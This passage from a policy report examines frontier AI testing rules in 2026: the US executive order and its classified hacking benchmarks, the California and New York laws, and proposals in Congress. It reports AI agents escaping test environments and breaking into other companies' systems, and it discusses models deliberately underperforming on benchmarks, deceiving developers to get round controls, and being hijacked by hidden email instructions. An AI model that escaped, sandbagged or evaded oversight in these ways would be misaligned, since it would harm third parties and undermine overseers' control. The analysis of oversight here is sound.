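China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to address AI (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Article 20, quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation". This gives regulators a firmer legal basis for new tests but does not set any. *Boiling the Frog* also describes planned rules for AI agents in sensitive sectors. Under these rules, regulators would decide which uses to permit and could require filing, testing and product recalls. Agents need different tests because an agent can answer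 all 3,000 questions acceptably and still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

China has no single national AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The existing standard already covers the stages from collecting training data to monitoring a live service, so the new standards would make the most difference if they added tests in which someone attacks the system.

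## The United States: voluntary federal tests and binding state laws

No US law requires companies to let the federal government test frontier models before release, whereas Chinese rules require pre-release government testing for most public chatbots. Federal testers rely on voluntary agreements with developers. California and New York have passed laws that bind the same companies, but these mainly require developers to publish how they test their models and to report serious incidents.

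### Five agreements and a model that could hack

CAISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements from 2024. In May 2026 it renegotiated those agreements and signed similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. CAISI leads TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that by May 2026 drew on more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The government did not publish the agreements or explain what it would do if a model did badly.

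A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at hacking. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the White House set up a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

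By early May, the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted the government to see models first but not block them. The order President Trump signed a month later came close to that position.

### Section 3 of the June order

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with frontier models in its third section. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

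1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Government testers measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" on classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, decides where the threshold lies, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
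4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

News reports often misstate when the 30 days fall. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to sell it to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government's window can open on 1 September and closes on 1 October, so officials could see the model two months before the public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 30 days as a period before public release. On that reading, the window would fall in October, when the banks and power companies would already have the model.

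The section also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. A developer can therefore skip all four steps without breaking the order.

Early access is useful only if somebody fixes the security holes the model finds. Another section of the order therefore creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate their searches for these holes. Without coordination, ten banks might use the same model to scan the same software library and report the same hole, while another library goes unexamined. The clearinghouse is also meant to confirm that the holes are real and decide which patches should go out first.

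### What a hacking score leaves out

The benchmarks measure how well a model attacks other people's software, not whether the model itself has flaws, and the order does not require it to be free of them. The order would not cover a low-scoring model even if a sentence hidden in an email could hijack it. A high score would bring a model under the order, but the only consequence would be early access for the government and the partners. The developer could still release it with weak safeguards once the 30 days were over.

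The threshold is hard to set. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the NSA covers any model that solves at least 50. The margin of error at that score is about ten points either way, so two equally capable models could easily fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The number of attempts also matters, as it did in CAISI's hijacking tests. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. A dangerous model could therefore score below the threshold if the test allows only one try per task. It could also do so by deliberately underperforming. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders cannot check how the NSA handles these problems.

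### Voluntary tests and a forced withdrawal

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both from public use and worked with the government on their security before making them available again.

Next, at officials' request, OpenAI limited the 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

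| Models | Government involvement before the framework was finished | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export controls on 12 June | Withdrawn, then available again after security work |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Preview of its abilities, then a request to limit the launch | Limited launch on 26 June, public launch on 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Access before release | Google disclosed the access on 21 July |

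Critics concluded that the federal tests were voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system a de facto regime of involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. The two think tanks come from different political camps, so their criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan.

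The administration's defenders can reply that export controls rest on separate powers unrelated to the order. The legal site Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block one that lacked it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI began working with officials on its launch before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation.

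Even so, a company that has seen a competitor temporarily lose its best products will find it hard to refuse a request. The order's ban on licensing gives the company little protection, because the government can use another law.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an escaped agent had hacked into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). By September, Anthropic had disclosed another such incident.

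The companies were testing hacking ability, which the federal benchmarks also measure. An agent that scores highly on such a test may also be able to break out of the test environment. The models did the damage while their developers were still testing them, so a government review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them. OpenAI also faces a class action over the incident. The plaintiffs allege that it violated a computer-fraud law and argue that it cannot escape liability on the grounds that the agent acted on its own.

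### A finished framework that nobody can read

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been completed by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials showed the final text to a larger group of companies but did not let them scan or photograph it.

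What the public knows comes mostly from people who attended that meeting. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports the following:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
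- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release.

A developer may retrain a model or change its safeguards several times in the final weeks before release, so results from an early version may no longer apply. But if testers find a serious problem in a nearly finished product, the developer has little time to fix it and is under pressure to launch on schedule. Testing an early version and then checking the final one would avoid this trade-off but take more work.

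The framework reportedly excludes open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that these do not yet match the best closed American models. A voluntary system would not reach Chinese developers in any case. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3.

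The exemption still leaves a gap for American open models. Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. CAISI can test open models after their release, as it did with Kimi K3, but by then criminals can use them too.

The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it, and it does not appear to have come out since. There also appears to be no public list of the models that have gone through the finished process. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is an obvious candidate because it was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk.

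### Promises and a task force

The break-ins led to a second round of voluntary measures. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends), to undergo independent audits, and to give a board-level committee progress reports on their internal controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no announced enforcement mechanism.

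This commitment goes beyond the June order in one respect, since it covers internal controls, which apply while a model is still in the laboratory. Its value will depend on the auditors. An auditor would probably have needed access to test logs and security settings, not just company policies, to notice that an agent could reach the open internet.

In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It told developers to report incidents and began work with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so results may come around February 2027. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. US stockbrokers already have such a body, but it answers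 to a government regulator that can overrule it. An AI body without a regulator above it would depend on the companies' willingness to discipline each other.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

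The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack by itself. A company must publish a framework describing how it tests for these risks, how it decides that a risk is too high, and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in them. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

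The law makes the company's own promises enforceable but does not prescribe any test. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will attack a model's safeguards for two weeks before every launch. If it launches a model after only three days of this testing, the state's attorney general can sue it. A promise of "appropriate testing" would be much harder to enforce, so companies have a reason to write vaguely.

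New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to apply from January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer designs its own tests and publishes its framework | The developer designs its own tests and publishes its safety protocols |
| Outside checks | The developer must disclose its use of outside evaluators but need not use any | A new office in the state's financial regulator assesses developers |
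| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The EU could fine a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53's main duties cover, up to €15 million. Such a company may worry more about bad press than about the state's fine, which is one argument for making it publish its results.

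The incident rules have a serious gap. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the state laws do not cover the incident at Hugging Face. In California, the reason is probably the definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. An agent that escapes from a test and steals another company's data may therefore fall outside every category.

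*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the law's rationale. Regulating too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It lets companies choose their methods, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

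So far, California's approach relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluators and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think the state will have to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. Illinois has adopted a similar approach, so California's decisions will matter elsewhere too.

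New York may go further. In November 2026, news reports described a plan for the state to test models itself, which would let its officials compare a company's published results with their own. Neither state's disclosure rules make that comparison possible. New York would need access to unreleased models, people who know how to attack them, and test environments that an agent cannot escape.

### Proposals in Congress

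Federal lawmakers disagree about whether anyone should be able to keep a model off the market, and about who would have to prove what. Two proposals from the autumn take widely different positions.

Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

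On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed the much stricter *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing before advanced systems are used or deployed and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. If "used" includes use inside the developer's own laboratory, testing would be required before the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened.

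The two proposals would treat an uncertain case differently. Suppose tests suggest, but do not prove, that a model could help an amateur attack a power grid. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could probably release the model, because officials would struggle to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, the company would first need an independent test, and the model might fall under the ban. Anthropic's approach protects companies from officials who act on weak evidence or political grudges, but weak evidence is often all that anyone has about a new model, as the earlier sections on testing show.

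The Center for American Progress suggests a compromise. Congress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress could override it. The think tank describes two bills already introduced, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

A mandatory system would also need a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order already provides the basis for this, because a government benchmark can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That is true for hacking at most, since the order creates no comparable benchmark for biological weapons or for how easily an outsider can hijack a model.

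Whether federal law should override state laws is also disputed. A bipartisan draft from June would temporarily suspend some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and Anthropic's draft would override some too. Anthropic conceded that its draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but the public could lose the reports it now receives if Congress replaced SB 53 with something weaker.

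None of these proposals had become law by early December. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report.

### Secret questions and secret rules

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the August framework "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Smaller developers complain that, as Fortune (2026) reports, much of the industry does not know which models the framework includes, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

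Even the companies that saw the text lack a usable definition. One source told Axios that the government's position amounted to "you know what I mean". A large developer can call an official and ask, but a start-up without contacts in Washington may find out only when it is about to launch.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark questions secret. If they were public, a developer could train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA considers possible. But this does not justify hiding the procedure. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not classified. The government could publish the definition of a covered model, the timetable and the rules for choosing partners without revealing the questions. China's internet regulator also keeps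 its tests secret, but companies there can at least read the national standard.

The choice of partners has the most potential for abuse. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month early can repair its systems before its competitors can. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could favour political allies, for example by giving one party's national committee early access before an election. This example is hypothetical, and there is no public evidence of such favouritism, but outsiders could not easily detect it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for partners based on the functions they perform. A company could then qualify because it runs a power grid, for example, and outsiders could see why it was chosen.

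### What a delay costs

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. UK AISI puts open-weight models, many of them Chinese, only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities. A full 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead.

The actual cost is probably lower. The order allows a delay of at most 30 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited launch. A developer can also continue its own tests and sell older models in the meantime. The delay is useful if the partners spend it repairing software, since criminals will get comparable abilities from open models a few months later. It is hardest to defend when the government takes the full 30 days but the partners have no staff to act on what the model finds.

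Uncertainty may be a larger burden. A company can plan for a fixed 30-day review, but not for a request made a few days before a launch to limit it, or for a withdrawal of unknown length like Anthropic's. Published rules would reduce this burden without shortening any tests.

### Who checks the evaluator

The Federation of American Scientists notes that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, nobody outside the process can notice it. The Federation proposes adding assessors from research centres that the government funds but does not run directly, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

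This would add time and cost, as the proposal acknowledges, although the centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the Defense Department. They are independent of the developers, but the department pays them and also oversees the NSA. They would therefore be better placed to catch technical mistakes than to resist pressure from the department.

The NSA also wants to use the models it would judge. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", and Defense One (2026) describes an aggressive effort to obtain and deploy the newest systems. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, it could gain from a security hole that stays open, while the trusted partners need it closed. But the NSA probably understands advanced hacking better than any other evaluator, and it needs the models to protect government networks. Adding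 a second assessor with a purely defensive job would reduce the conflict of interest while keeping the NSA's expertise.

Auditors whom developers choose and pay have a different conflict of interest, because they may not be hired again if they find too much. CAISI avoids both problems better than most testers, because it does not conduct espionage and developers do not pay it. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the order gives it no formal role of its own. The lead agencies must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among other officials.

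### Too few testers

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. The NSA has avoided steep cuts but lost leaders in what the institute calls a politically motivated purge. The order does not explain how either agency will find people to test frontier models.

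The government has some ways to staff the tests. TRAINS can borrow experts from other agencies, and the order expands a programme for hiring cybersecurity specialists. The developers' own staff can help run the tests, although that makes the results less independent. The Institute for Progress argues for more capacity at CAISI, which already has working relationships with the five developers.

Even with more staff, federal agencies would need safer places to test. In 2026, agents escaped from test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI, all of which have more experience with such tests than most federal agencies. A government laboratory will need to check that its test environment can contain the newest models before it runs hacking benchmarks on them.
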